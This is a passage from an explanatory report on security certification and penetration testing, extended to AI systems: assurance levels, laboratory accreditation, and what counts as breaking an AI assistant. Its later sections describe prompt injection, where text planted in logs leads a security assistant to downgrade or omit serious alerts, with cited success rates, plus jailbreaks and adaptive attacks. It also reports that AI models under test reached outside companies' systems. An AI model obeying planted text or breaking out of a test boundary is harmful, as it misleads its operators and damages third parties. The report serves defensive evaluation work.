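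The software found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certified products, or about 7% of the total. This is a minimum, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product record in the database, and 7% would be the true rate only if all the unmatched products were free of flaws. More than half of the 684 had a known vulnerability, but that isn't a good estimate of the true rate either, because those products were prominent enough to have a record.

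About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, so evaluators could not have looked them up, but the other 41% were already public. Some certified versions may have contained a patch, which the published documents often do not mention. In one case, however, the researchers found three vulnerabilities that were public before certification and that a maintenance update fixed three years after it. Searching public sources is the easiest step in the analysis, and it should have led to a fix or an explanation.

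The researchers counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts outside the target of evaluation. The evaluators may never have examined those parts, so the count is unfair to them, but it is close to what a buyer cares about. One certified network camera was evaluated on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network. Janovsky and colleagues therefore think its network interface probably went untested.

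The certified products had ordinary kinds of flaws. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, were the most common, with 892 vulnerabilities, followed by poor checking of inputs, with 487. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the fifteen most common in certified products.

The study also tested whether products that underwent stricter evaluation had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with negative values here meaning that products with higher levels did better. The AVA_VAN level had a correlation of −0.08 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.34 with their average severity. The older EAL grades had a correlation of −0.28 with severity and no statistically significant correlation with the number.

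Products at higher AVA_VAN levels thus had only slightly fewer known flaws, but the flaws tended to be less serious. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.34 seems moderate. The evaluation also may not have caused the difference. Simple products may be easier to certify at a high level and may have fewer ways to fail badly.

The results provide very little evidence about AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. Smart cards are a major group of products at those levels, and the researchers excluded them from this analysis because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. The software had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards. Together they affected 23 certificates, and one of them, ROCA, accounted for 16 of those.

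### ROCA and the paperclip

ROCA was a flaw in a cryptographic library made by the chip manufacturer Infineon. The library generated key pairs for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method, in a way that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Anyone with the private key from an identity card can sign documents in the owner's name. Researchers disclosed the flaw in 2017, when the library was already running in smart cards, identity cards and laptop security chips.

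Some of the affected chips had certificates at high assurance levels. Patel regards this as worse than a failure at a low level, because the evaluators had explicitly claimed resistance to attackers with high potential. The flaw was mathematical, and finding it took sophisticated cryptanalysis. An otherwise careful evaluation can miss a kind of weakness that nobody on the team thinks to look for.

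The flaw was also hard to trace from one certified product to another. In June 2017, an affected Austrian provider sent a warning to all EU member states. It named two vulnerable products and the company that had built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards were vulnerable too, but its government did not learn this until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

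Janovsky and colleagues later tried to reconstruct the connection from public certificates. Starting with the two products in the warning, they found more than a hundred related certificates, but not the Estonian card's. That card used a different certified chip with the same library, so the link appeared only when they searched for the library. In total, their software tied 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those.

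A certified component can also leave a product vulnerable if the product uses it wrongly. In 2019, researchers found that a certified smart card leaked information about its signing keys through small differences in timing, a flaw they called Minerva. The card relied on a separately certified cryptographic library, which offered a secure set of functions and a fast set. The library's security target accurately stated that the fast set had no protection against certain leaks, but the researchers think the card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake.

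The best-known failure against a low-effort attack involved a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal on which shoppers type their card's code. Patel recounts that researchers defeated it with a paperclip and a small hole in the case. If a proficient person with ordinary equipment, public information and easy access could do this within a day, the attack would score 4 points, too few for the product to pass at any AVA_VAN level.

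The scoring rules would therefore have produced the right verdict on the PIN-entry device if anyone had proposed the attack. Patel's explanation is that nobody had considered such a cheap attack. ROCA and the paperclip attack required very different amounts of skill, but in both cases the evaluators failed to find the attack, so they had nothing to score.

### What buyers take "vulnerability analysis" to mean

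Patel argues that people read more into the vulnerability analysis than into any other part of a certificate. The American scheme requires evaluators only to search public sources for known flaws and test the resulting hypotheses, assuming an attacker with little time, standard equipment and public knowledge. A buyer who hears that a product has been through vulnerability analysis and penetration testing may instead imagine skilled attackers spending weeks trying to break it.

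This is one of nine types of failure that Patel identifies over the life of an evaluation. Seven result from decisions by the vendor's product team:

- It draws the boundary of the evaluation badly.
- It chooses a protection profile that the product cannot satisfy.
- It claims functions that the shipped version lacks.
- It supplies poor evidence.
- It relies on cryptographic components that it does not understand.
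- It designs a product that is hard to test.
- It writes manuals that do not lead to the evaluated configuration.

The other two, limited vulnerability analysis and the ageing of certificates, result from how certification works. A vendor can lessen their effects but cannot remove them on its own.

A buyer who reads the documents can still easily miss some limits. Evaluators search for known flaws by name, so they will not look up an outdated library if the vendor never told them it was there. They can follow a prescribed procedure for functional tests, but no procedure guarantees finding an unknown flaw. How deep they go depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel suspects that commercial pressure matters too, because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

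Functional testing is uneven as well. A device may act both as a server, which accepts connections, and as a client, which starts them. Testing the server role is routine because the evaluator controls the other end. To test the client role, Patel sometimes had to copy test software onto the device. Some promised reactions, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test, are so hard to trigger that evaluators rely on a special version from the vendor, which differs slightly from the product customers buy. Evaluators also mostly test requirements one at a time, so they may miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact.

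Buyers can't see this variation from the word "certified". Patel therefore advises vendors who expect attackers above the basic level to commission deeper adversarial testing separately, rather than let the certificate imply that someone has already done it.

Patel's criticism has limits. The taxonomy gives no figures for how often each type of failure occurs, and Patel says that vulnerability analysis was the area furthest from his own laboratory work. The description of a short search against a basic attacker fits AVA_VAN.1 far better than an EUCC certificate at level "high", for which evaluators have to go beyond public databases and read design documents and source code. Buyers can still expect too much of "high" products, as ROCA showed.

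### The case for certification

The public record is biased against certification because it contains the flaws that evaluators missed but few of those they caught. If a laboratory finds a flaw during an evaluation, the vendor can fix it before the certificate is issued, and the details stay in the unpublished technical report. A fair assessment would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. Janovsky and colleagues had no comparison group, so their figures cannot show whether the certified products would have been worse without an evaluation.

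Patel also thinks the basic search is worth doing. If the vendor provides an honest list of components, evaluators reliably find flaws inherited from old libraries, along with other simple weaknesses. During functional tests, they may discover that a device silently accepts an outdated protocol or trusts a digital certificate it should reject. Few buyers have the equipment or time to check such things, and a vendor who expects a laboratory to check them has good reason to do so first.

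The correlation with severity is modest evidence in the same direction. It is roughly what one would expect if evaluators caught some serious problems and let many minor ones through, though it does not prove that evaluation prevents the worst flaws.

Certification documents are also useful after a flaw is found. Minerva traced the probable cause of the leak through the library's security target. Another team found a flaw in the chip inside Google's Titan security key, then spent between half a day and a day searching public certification reports for smart cards that might share it. Janovsky and colleagues repeated this search in 15 minutes with sec-certs and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library, mostly for electronic passports.

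## Who may perform the tests

A certificate's credibility depends on that of the people who searched the product for flaws. In the EU, every testing laboratory and certification body needs accreditation. Those that work at assurance level "high" also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority.

### Accreditation and authorisation

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough for its work. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), the Cybersecurity Act, a national accreditation body grants it for up to five years at a time. Applicants must have trained staff, the necessary equipment and procedures that others could reproduce, and they normally need liability insurance. They may subcontract work, but not through intermediaries, and they remain fully responsible for it.

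Accreditation is enough for certificates at level "substantial", as ENISA explains in its published answers on the EUCC. At level "high", a laboratory must also convince the national authority that it has the expertise to test against the skilled attackers assumed at this level. For technical domains and protection profiles, it needs further expertise to test methodically against attackers rated "moderate" or "high". It must also be able to protect the confidential material it receives.

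The authority holds structured interviews and reviews at least one pilot evaluation by the laboratory, although it may reuse evidence from an earlier authorisation. It then writes a report, which other countries' authorities may peer review. Certification bodies go through a similar assessment that includes a pilot certification, and at level "high" they must work with an authorised laboratory.

An authorisation covers only the product categories and protection profiles that the authority specifies. A laboratory authorised for smart cards could therefore evaluate the electricity network operator's AI assistant at level "high" only if its authorisation also covered that kind of product. The European Commission's EUCC regulation does not require the pilot evaluation to involve the same kind of product as the authorisation. An authority that took AI seriously would probably require this anyway,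 since a good evaluation of a firewall is weak evidence that a laboratory can test a language model.

Renewal is another weak point. An authorisation lasts no longer than the laboratory's accreditation, but the laboratory can renew it without a new pilot evaluation. That seems reasonable for smart cards, where laboratories have long experience. It is harder to defend for AI systems, because a laboratory could renew after five years without showing that it can attack the models then on the market.

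### Who may issue a "high" certificate

Under Article 56(6) of the Cybersecurity Act, the national authority issues "high" certificates. Another certification body may issue one only if the authority approves that certificate in advance or has given the body a general delegation to issue them.

| Organisation | What it needs at "substantial" | What it needs at "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Accreditation | Accreditation, and authorisation for the product category |
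| Certification body outside the national authority | Accreditation | Accreditation, authorisation for the product category, and either a general delegation or approval of each certificate |

If a public authority must approve each certificate, it considers every "high" product before the certification body issues the certificate. Under a general delegation, the authority supervises the certification body but need not look at each product. Both routes produce a certificate at the same level, so buyers who care about the difference would have to find out which route the issuing country uses.

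The national authority supervises the scheme and may also issue certificates itself, so the Act requires member states to keep the two activities strictly separate. An authority's own certification body also needs accreditation.

A general delegation from the national authority is enough for a private certification body's EUCC certificates to be valid throughout the EU. For recognition outside the EU, however, ENISA says that members of the Common Criteria's recognition arrangement accept these certificates only if the national authority oversees each one.

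The EUCC's ban on self-assessment also limits how an AI vendor can use its own test results. Many vendors employ people to attack their models before release, and these testers' findings may be useful evidence. However, the European Commission's rules let a laboratory reuse earlier evaluation results only if they come from a previous certification under the EUCC, another EU scheme or a national scheme, so a vendor's own report doesn't qualify.

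### Qualifications of individual testers

The Cybersecurity Act requires laboratories to meet the relevant harmonised standard for testing laboratories but does not name it. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers a laboratory's methods, equipment, records and impartiality. It applies to laboratories of every kind, so it does not specify what a security evaluator has to know.

ISO/IEC 19896 sets out the knowledge, skills and experience that individual testers need, with separate parts for people who test cryptographic modules and people who carry out Common Criteria evaluations. In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government and other important systems through its CHECK scheme, which requires qualified individuals to lead the work. CREST, a non-profit membership body, accredits companies and examines individual testers.

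Some of the most specific rules in EU law apply to the financial sector. They come from Articles 26 and 27 of DORA and from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed requirements for threat-led penetration tests. For an external team, these include:

- a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming (simulated attacks on a whole organisation)
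- at least two more testers, each with at least two years' experience
- participation in at least five earlier assignments between them
- at least five references for the company
- insurance that covers misconduct and negligence
- skills that include writing exploits, analysing vulnerabilities, deceiving staff and getting into buildings

The bank or insurer chooses the testers, but it must give the authority evidence of their qualifications before signing a contract. If the authority finds that the testers do not meet the requirements, the firm may not hire them. The rules allow exceptions when no suitable team is available, but the firm must record how it will reduce the extra risk.

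These criteria could select the wrong people to test AI systems. An experienced team that has never attacked a language model could meet all of them, while researchers with a strong record of breaking models might fail because they have never tested a bank's security. Years of experience are a reasonable measure of skill in a settled field, but for AI systems an authority would learn more by giving the team a model with known weaknesses and seeing how many it finds.

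### When internal testers are allowed

Unlike the EUCC, DORA lets some firms use their own employees as testers. The authority must approve this, and the European Commission's rules require a written policy on the testers' competence and conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the previous 12 months. The firm must also disclose in its test reports that it used internal testers.

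A firm that uses internal testers must still bring in external testers for every third test, and a team that mixes the two counts as internal. The specialists who research the likely attackers always come from outside the firm. Article 26 of DORA requires the largest banks, those classed as "significant", to use external testers every time.

The difference from the EUCC makes sense because the results have different readers. A firm and its supervisors use a threat-led test to learn what to repair, so the firm harms itself if its own staff test it leniently. A certificate is meant to convince outsiders, and the vendor profits if they believe it. Employees may be better at finding certain flaws because they know their own systems well, but a buyer cannot tell whether they reported everything they found.

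### The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory

A vendor barred from assessing its own system still has influence, because it selects and pays the laboratory. Patel draws on earlier work by security economists, who argue that this arrangement creates a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so sellers have little reason to pay for quality.

Buyers cannot see the quality of an evaluation. Two laboratories might both apply AVA_VAN.3 and issue certificates that look the same, even if one searched far more imaginatively than the other. A vendor that wants a certificate quickly therefore has a reason to prefer the less imaginative one. If the product later fails, much of the harm falls on customers who had no say in the choice of laboratory. This can happen without any dishonesty, because evaluators always have to decide when to stop looking.

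The European Parliament and Council set several rules against this pressure. A laboratory must be independent of the vendor and the product, and it may not do consultancy work that conflicts with its independence. A company that helped an AI vendor design a product's filters could not then evaluate that product. The pay of senior managers and evaluators may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. But this rule does not cover the laboratory's own income, which still rises when more vendors choose it.

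A second safeguard is review by people the vendor did not hire to do the testing. Patel says each test result needs enough evidence, such as recorded network traffic and screenshots, for a sceptical reviewer to reconstruct what happened. This makes it hard to invent a test or misreport its outcome. The evidence is less useful for detecting a shallow search for attacks, because it covers only those the evaluators tried.

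National authorities also monitor certificates after issue. Each year they must sample at least 4% of EUCC certificates, chosen according to risk. If they chose at random, a certificate valid for five years would have slightly less than a one-in-five chance of being selected in that time. The authority can then ask for an additional review, but under the European Commission's rules, the certification body that issued the certificate carries out that review with help from the laboratory that did the original work, so they may overlook the same thing twice.

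Stricter rules apply once a laboratory or certification body is found to have broken its obligations. The authority can then have a different laboratory re-evaluate the affected products, and the certification body must decide whether each certificate stands. Using a different laboratory for some of the routine samples too would be a modest change, and would directly compare how thoroughly laboratories search for vulnerabilities.

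At least once every five years, the European Commission and authorities from at least two other member states peer review each national authority. They check how it supervises laboratories, whether it separates supervision from issuing certificates, and whether the staff who issue "high" certificates have the right expertise. These reviews should discourage countries from attracting business with lenient supervision, but they are too infrequent and too remote from individual products to reveal a single superficial evaluation.

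Together, these safeguards protect well against fraud and obvious incompetence, but much less well against an evaluator who stops looking too soon. The national authority's approval of each certificate probably helps most, provided the authority has staff who can ask why the laboratory did not try a particular attack. Few authorities are likely to have many such staff for AI systems yet.

### Independent evaluators of AI models

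A separate group of testers evaluates the most capable AI models, under different rules. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps providers comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, providers should have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. They must send any available reports from these evaluators to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises providers.

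The appendix describes a qualified evaluator in general terms. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect the provider's confidential information. A provider may do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. The appendix does not require evaluators to be accredited or authorised, so the provider largely judges for itself who is qualified. The conflict of interest found in product certification also arises here, with fewer safeguards.

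In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the European Commission promises to propose criteria for these evaluators and clarify what qualifications they need. It notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It therefore plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. This would give providers the option of a European evaluator and support the AI Office's work.

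The plan states in a footnote that the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". The EUCC regulation defines both testing laboratories and certification bodies as conformity assessment bodies, so the new organisation could not act as either in a certification. Its reports may help a provider comply with the AI Act but could not lead directly to a certificate at level "high".

The capacity will also assess what models can do and how well providers' safeguards limit systemic risks. Its results will therefore mostly concern attacks made with a model's help, not attacks on the product itself.

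Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test advanced models. Because they are publicly funded, they do not need to win vendors' business. The European Commission cites UK AISI research on the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without human help. That research is useful to regulators, but it measures a model's skill at attacking rather than its resistance to attack. For its tests to count as a laboratory evaluation under the EUCC, either institute would still have to meet the EU's accreditation rules and, at level "high", the authorisation rules too.

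American states have begun to legislate on AI auditors, with California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. An audit may only check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, which takes different skills from breaking into a product. A buyer should therefore not assume that a legally recognized auditor is competent at penetration testing.

### Containment as a qualification

In several cases in 2026, AI models under test reached the systems of outside companies because the test environments were misconfigured. An ordinary penetration tester decides which systems to attack and can usually keep to a list, but a model acting through tooling chooses many of its own steps. A wrong network setting can therefore turn a test into a real intrusion before anybody notices.

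The qualifications for testing AI systems should therefore include containment, meaning the ability to keep a test and its effects within agreed limits. The European Commission's current conditions for authorising a "high" laboratory cover its expertise and its protection of confidential information, but they include no specific condition that its tests must not affect outsiders.

DORA's rules for testers are a better starting point. They forbid testers from including systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation, and they require "kill switches" that stop the test when it exceeds its scope or end date. Testers must remove any malware they installed, and the firm must consider possible effects on third parties before the test begins. The European Commission wrote these rules for tests on live banking systems, where a mistake could interrupt payments.

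For AI systems, an authority could use the pilot evaluation to check whether the laboratory can contain the model. The laboratory would list every system the model could reach, then show that connections to anything else fail. Staff would need to watch the model's actions during the test and be able to stop it without its cooperation. The laboratory would also need a plan for warning an outside company if something went wrong. These checks are fairly inexpensive, and an assessor can see directly whether the safeguards work.

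Containment can make a test less realistic. An assistant cut off from its usual tools may behave differently, and evaluators could miss flaws that appear only when it has real records and functions to use. Simulated environments can reduce this problem. The European Commission plans to expand "cyber ranges", which are controlled copies of digital systems where testing does not affect the real ones. In the network operator's case, the evaluators could connect the assistant to a copy of the work-order system, so that a successful attack would send only a simulated repair crew to the wrong substation.

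The need for containment also varies with the test. Trying to make a simple chatbot reveal its system prompt poses little danger to outsiders. The danger is much greater if the product can run code or use the internet, or if the laboratory uses an AI model as part of its own equipment. An authority could therefore require proof of containment only for evaluations that involve such systems, which would spare smaller laboratories an unnecessary burden.

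## What counts as breaking an AI system

Before a laboratory can score an attack on an AI system, it has to decide whether the attack worked. With ordinary products this is rarely in doubt, because the tester can show evidence of having read a protected file, logged in as an administrator or taken the service down. But an AI system can fail its owner badly even while the owner keeps control of every file, account and server.

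### A failure without a break-in

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) illustrates the problem with an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. The assistant reads incoming alerts, summarises the logs behind them, looks up known threats and recommends a severity rating for each incident. It can also update tickets and start prepared response procedures, but it needs a human's approval for destructive actions. It must not downgrade, close or leave out a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

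The attacker in the example is an outsider who has no account on the system, cannot see the system prompt and cannot change the weights. But the assistant reads web pages, email headers and log entries, and outsiders write some of that text. The attacker plants an instruction there, the assistant obeys it and downgrades a serious alert, and no analyst looks at the incident in time. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no stolen password and runs no code on the assistant's servers, so a tester who counted only unauthorised access would not report it.

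*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often such attacks work on a simpler assistant that could advise but not act. The attacker also had no credentials. Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial security logs, planted text in the malicious entries and gave the logs to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The experiment combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, and used 120 malicious entries for each of the 48 combinations.

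On average, the attacks succeeded in 26.6% of cases with no real defence and in 11.8% with the strongest one. The model is old and the logs were synthetic, so these rates are a poor guide to current products, but they show that the failure in the example can happen without any access to the defender's systems. *LogJack* (2026), a set of 42 test cases for AI agents that debug cloud systems, is based on the same weakness, because error logs commonly include text that users typed into the application.

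### A definition with four conditions

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define the penetration of an AI system as "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that violates at least one operational objective under an explicit threat model. AI-governed behaviour is anything that a learned model materially shapes, such as a summary, a recommendation or a call to a tool. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should preserve even under attack. A finding has to meet four conditions:

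- **A feasible path.** The assumed attacker can really influence the system this way. Altering the weights counts only if that attacker could reach them.
- **A stated threat model.** The tester specifies what access, abilities and limits the attacker has.
- **Observable behaviour.** The tester records what the system did, and under which conditions.
- **A violated objective.** The behaviour causes or materially contributes to a failure of something the system was supposed to preserve.

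Ordinary break-ins still count, since a stolen password can lead to the same kind of failure. The definition also excludes a lot, as three cases show.

Suppose the assistant labels an unusual but genuine alert as harmless. The objective has failed, perhaps with serious consequences, but nobody induced the failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues class this as a "non-security model failure", which may be a matter for quality assurance. It may still matter to a security tester, because if attackers can discover that the assistant always underrates one type of intrusion, they can choose that type on purpose, and the same error then meets all four conditions.

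In the next case, an analyst asks an innocent question and the assistant recommends deleting logs that the investigation needs. The answer is harmful, but it isn't a penetration either, because there is no attacker. A buyer who worries about bad advice in normal use would need a different kind of evaluation.

The hardest case is a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to disregard its restrictions. If someone persuades the assistant to write an insulting poem, there is an attacker, a feasible path and a recorded result, but the poem does not affect how the assistant handles incidents. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this a "behavioral susceptibility", which may justify monitoring or more tests but does not count as a penetration. The same poem from a public chatbot could count as one if the chatbot's operator had made preventing abusive content an objective.

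The verdict therefore depends on the objectives written down before the test, and a vendor that writes few of them makes its product hard to "penetrate". Certification already has this problem. Common Criteria (2022) defines an exploitable vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can use to violate the product's security functional requirements in its intended environment. This definition does not require a break-in, so the attack on the alert assistant could count if the security target contained a requirement against it. So, at least for certification, the gap that Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe comes partly from how the requirements are written.

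The definition of a break has to be precise. In Pandey and Bhujang's worst result, planted text made the undefended model omit the attack, play it down or advise no action in 96% of its summaries. None of those summaries explicitly labelled the entry as benign, so a tester who counted only explicit labels would have recorded a success rate of zero for the same outputs.

Human review further complicates what counts as a break. An analyst might confirm a downgrade after reading a misleading summary, which would satisfy a rule that requires only confirmation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as an indirect violation if the assistant's output materially shaped the decision, and they treat human oversight as a control that can fail. Their view seems right, but it makes the test harder to run, because a laboratory would have to either have analysts use the system during the test or decide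 in advance which omissions would mislead a competent analyst.

### Requirements for a component that nobody can list

Once the objective is written down, an evaluator still needs a way to test it. Patel objects that Common Criteria tests work through lists, and a learned component has no list to work through. For example, a vendor might claim that its assistant never treats retrieved text as an instruction, but nobody can list all the texts that could disprove this.

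Patel describes much of an evaluator's work as attempting something forbidden and checking that the product blocks it. The product must also block it for the right reason. A device that rejects a forged digital certificate only because of an unrelated error does not pass.

It is much harder to establish why a learned model refused. The assistant might leave an alert's severity unchanged because it reliably treats log text as evidence, or because its training covered one familiar trick. Pandey and Bhujang found signs of the second explanation. In the classification task, a well-known kind of planted text never worked on gpt-4o-mini, which they think is consistent with safety training against it. A different kind worked on 68% of entries when the model had no real defence.

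One way around the problem is to set a limit on how often the component may fail. Biometric products offer a precedent, since many of them use learned models to recognise faces or fingerprints. A Common Criteria module for biometric verification has optional requirements for detecting presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the sensor a fake, such as a copied fingerprint. The test document from the Biometrics iTC, the technical community behind the module, uses terms such as "false accept rate" and has a separate term for how often impostors' presentation attacks are accepted. Another Common Criteria protection profile defines its own requirements for attack detection and biometric verification, which the standard permits where its catalogue has no suitable ones. Certification can evidently accommodate some components even when nobody can list everything they might do.

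This precedent applies only partly to language models. A fingerprint reader checks one thing, whether this is the right person, and testers can group fakes by material and method. A language model accepts any text and can fail differently on each of its tasks. An error rate therefore seems workable for a narrow decision, such as whether to lower an alert's severity, but not for "secure behaviour" in general. The preparatory work is also unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists evaluation methods, a classification of multi-turn attacks, and a map of security objectives against AI components as suggested projects.

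A vendor can also make part of the claim depend on ordinary code instead of the model. Suppose code in the ticket system rejects every downgrade that lacks an analyst's confirmation. An evaluator can list every function that changes an alert's severity and every role that may call it, then test them all. The result holds whatever the model writes, though the code does not protect against a misleading summary. An evaluator can count this protection towards certification only if the code is part of the target of evaluation.

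### Where the boundary lies

What a certificate could establish also depends on the boundary of the target of evaluation, since evaluators do not check anything outside it. The Common Criteria warn against misrepresenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the entire product. For the alert assistant, there are three plausible boundaries:

| Boundary | What it contains | What a certificate could establish | What would remain unknown |
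|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The weights and the software that runs them | How often this model version followed planted text in the laboratory's own set-up | How it behaves with the vendor's system prompt, filters and tooling |
| Application | Also the system prompt, retrieval, filters and tooling | Whether planted text could cause a forbidden downgrade in the evaluated configuration | Whether a customer's data sources, permissions and staff match the assumptions |
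| Whole deployment | Also one customer's data, accounts, monitoring and analysts | Whether serious incidents reached an analyst at that organisation during the test | How the product performs elsewhere, or there after a change |

A certificate for the model alone would be the easiest to misread, because the success rate also depends on the instructions and software around the model. Pandey and Bhujang changed only these and kept the same model, and the average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%.

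Their defences also interacted badly. The most successful kind of planted text in the classification task worked on 68% of entries with the bare prompt, but on only 15% when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted data. The rate was 22% when the researchers added a keyword filter to that prompt, and 33% when they instead restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. With 120 entries each, the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but 33% is probably a real deterioration. The defence that produced the 33% rate had the best average across all tasks. A laboratory therefore can't test a model and its safeguards separately and then combine the results.

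Research on agents that run IT systems supports the same conclusion. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment that attacked agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by planting text in system telemetry (the measurements and logs that software produces). The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on average. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter that cleaned the telemetry before the agent read it blocked attacks of this kind without harming normal performance. Both papers summarise other people's experiments, so their results should be treated with some caution. If they are right, a certificate for the model would record a severe weakness that the finished product might not have.

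Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to assess the AI system as deployed, including permissions, monitoring and the human workflow. Existing AI certification also tends to apply to larger systems. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), which describes an attempt to find a system suitable for certification, notes that the catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer requires the AI component to be part of a larger, integrated system.

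However, the whole deployment fits the Common Criteria awkwardly. The standard has no criteria for administrative measures unrelated to a product's security functions, and the EUCC certifies only products. A vendor also cannot produce evidence about its customers' logs, accounts and analysts. The application is probably the widest boundary a vendor can support for a product certificate. In the security target, the vendor would then have to state the rest as assumptions, such as which data sources outsiders can write to and which actions the assistant may take.

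The verdict depends partly on which settings and permissions the evaluation assumes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues classify attacks that work only with certain settings or permissions as "conditional penetration." If those settings fall outside the evaluated configuration, the product can keep its certificate even though some customers may use them. A buyer should compare its own permissions with those in the security target before relying on the result.

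### Success rates and repeated attempts

A conventional exploit usually works every time if the conditions are right, but planted text may work on one run and fail on the next because a model's output can vary with its settings, context and chance. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want test reports to include the number of trials, the success rate and the exact configuration. They don't specify how many trials are enough, but suggest the number should depend on the potential damage as well as the probability.

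Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and none succeeds. If each trial has a probability *p* of success, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the probability of 300 failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When no trial succeeds, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

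A 1% limit on the success rate per attempt still allows an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table applies the same two calculations to test runs of different lengths.

| Trials, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate per attempt (95% confidence) | Chance that 100 attempts include a success, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
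| 120 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The right-hand column shows the worst case still compatible with the test, though the true rate could be zero. The top row corresponds to the combinations in which Pandey and Bhujang saw no successes among 120 entries. Even if those entries were independent trials, the result could not rule out an attack that nearly always succeeds within 100 attempts.

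Whether an attacker gets 100 attempts depends on the product. When an attack on the alert assistant fails, an analyst sees a serious incident and may shut the attacker out. If the defenders react after five attempts, an attack with a 1% success rate works in only about 5% of campaigns. A public chatbot may allow thousands of attempts at almost no cost.

An attack potential rating can account for this difference through elapsed time and window of opportunity, much as the methodology's login-code example converts guesses into hours. At one automated attempt a minute, an attack that works 1% of the time takes 100 minutes on average, which scores 0 points for elapsed time. A low success rate therefore adds little to an attack's score unless something limits or exposes the attempts.

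The calculations also rely on the trials being independent. Pandey and Bhujang set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. At that setting, a model usually gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating one entry 300 times would add little information to a single trial. The researchers used different entries but generated them from templates. Real logs may vary in ways that the templates don't, in which case the limits in the table would be too optimistic for a live system.

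The biggest limitation is that the figures apply only to the kinds of attack the tester tried, and running more trials cannot fix this. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text on a classification task with no real defence. Two of them failed on all 240 entries, so a tester who tried only those two could have claimed a success rate below about 1.2%. A third kind succeeded on 68% of entries in the same task with the same model.

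An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, would look for that third kind. Each failure helps the attacker choose the next text, so the attempts are no longer independent and the chance of success can rise during the campaign. The 1% limit and the 63% figure apply only if every attempt has the same fixed chance of success. Pandey and Bhujang did not study attackers who learn from the model's responses, so their rates may well understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Measuring that requires experiments with adaptive attacks, and the results depend on what the attacker can see and change.

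Testers cannot rely on success rates from earlier publications, either. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated assistant and calibrated it to published findings on prompt injection. For the well-known kind of planted text, the simulation predicted that 92% of malicious entries would pass as benign without a real defence, but none did with the real model.

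## How access to weights, prompts and tooling changes the attacker being modelled

Attackers and testers who adapt to a defence learn from every attempt, and how much they learn depends on what they can see and change. A laboratory that can only send messages to an assistant tests it as an outsider would, while one that holds the weights can try attacks that few outsiders could. Readers of a test report therefore need to know what access the testers had and which real attackers have it too.

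Black-box testers use only the public interface, and white-box testers have full access to the internals. "Grey-box" covers everything in between, but people use it for different kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for testers who can, for example, train the model further or see the probabilities behind its answers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that runs another firm's model and holds the prompts, logs and records of tool use, but not the weights. An attacker may have either kind of access without the other. For example, a customer who can train a model further may never have seen the operator's system prompt. If a laboratory describes its test only as "grey-box", readers can't tell which attacker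 it imitated.

### Who has which access

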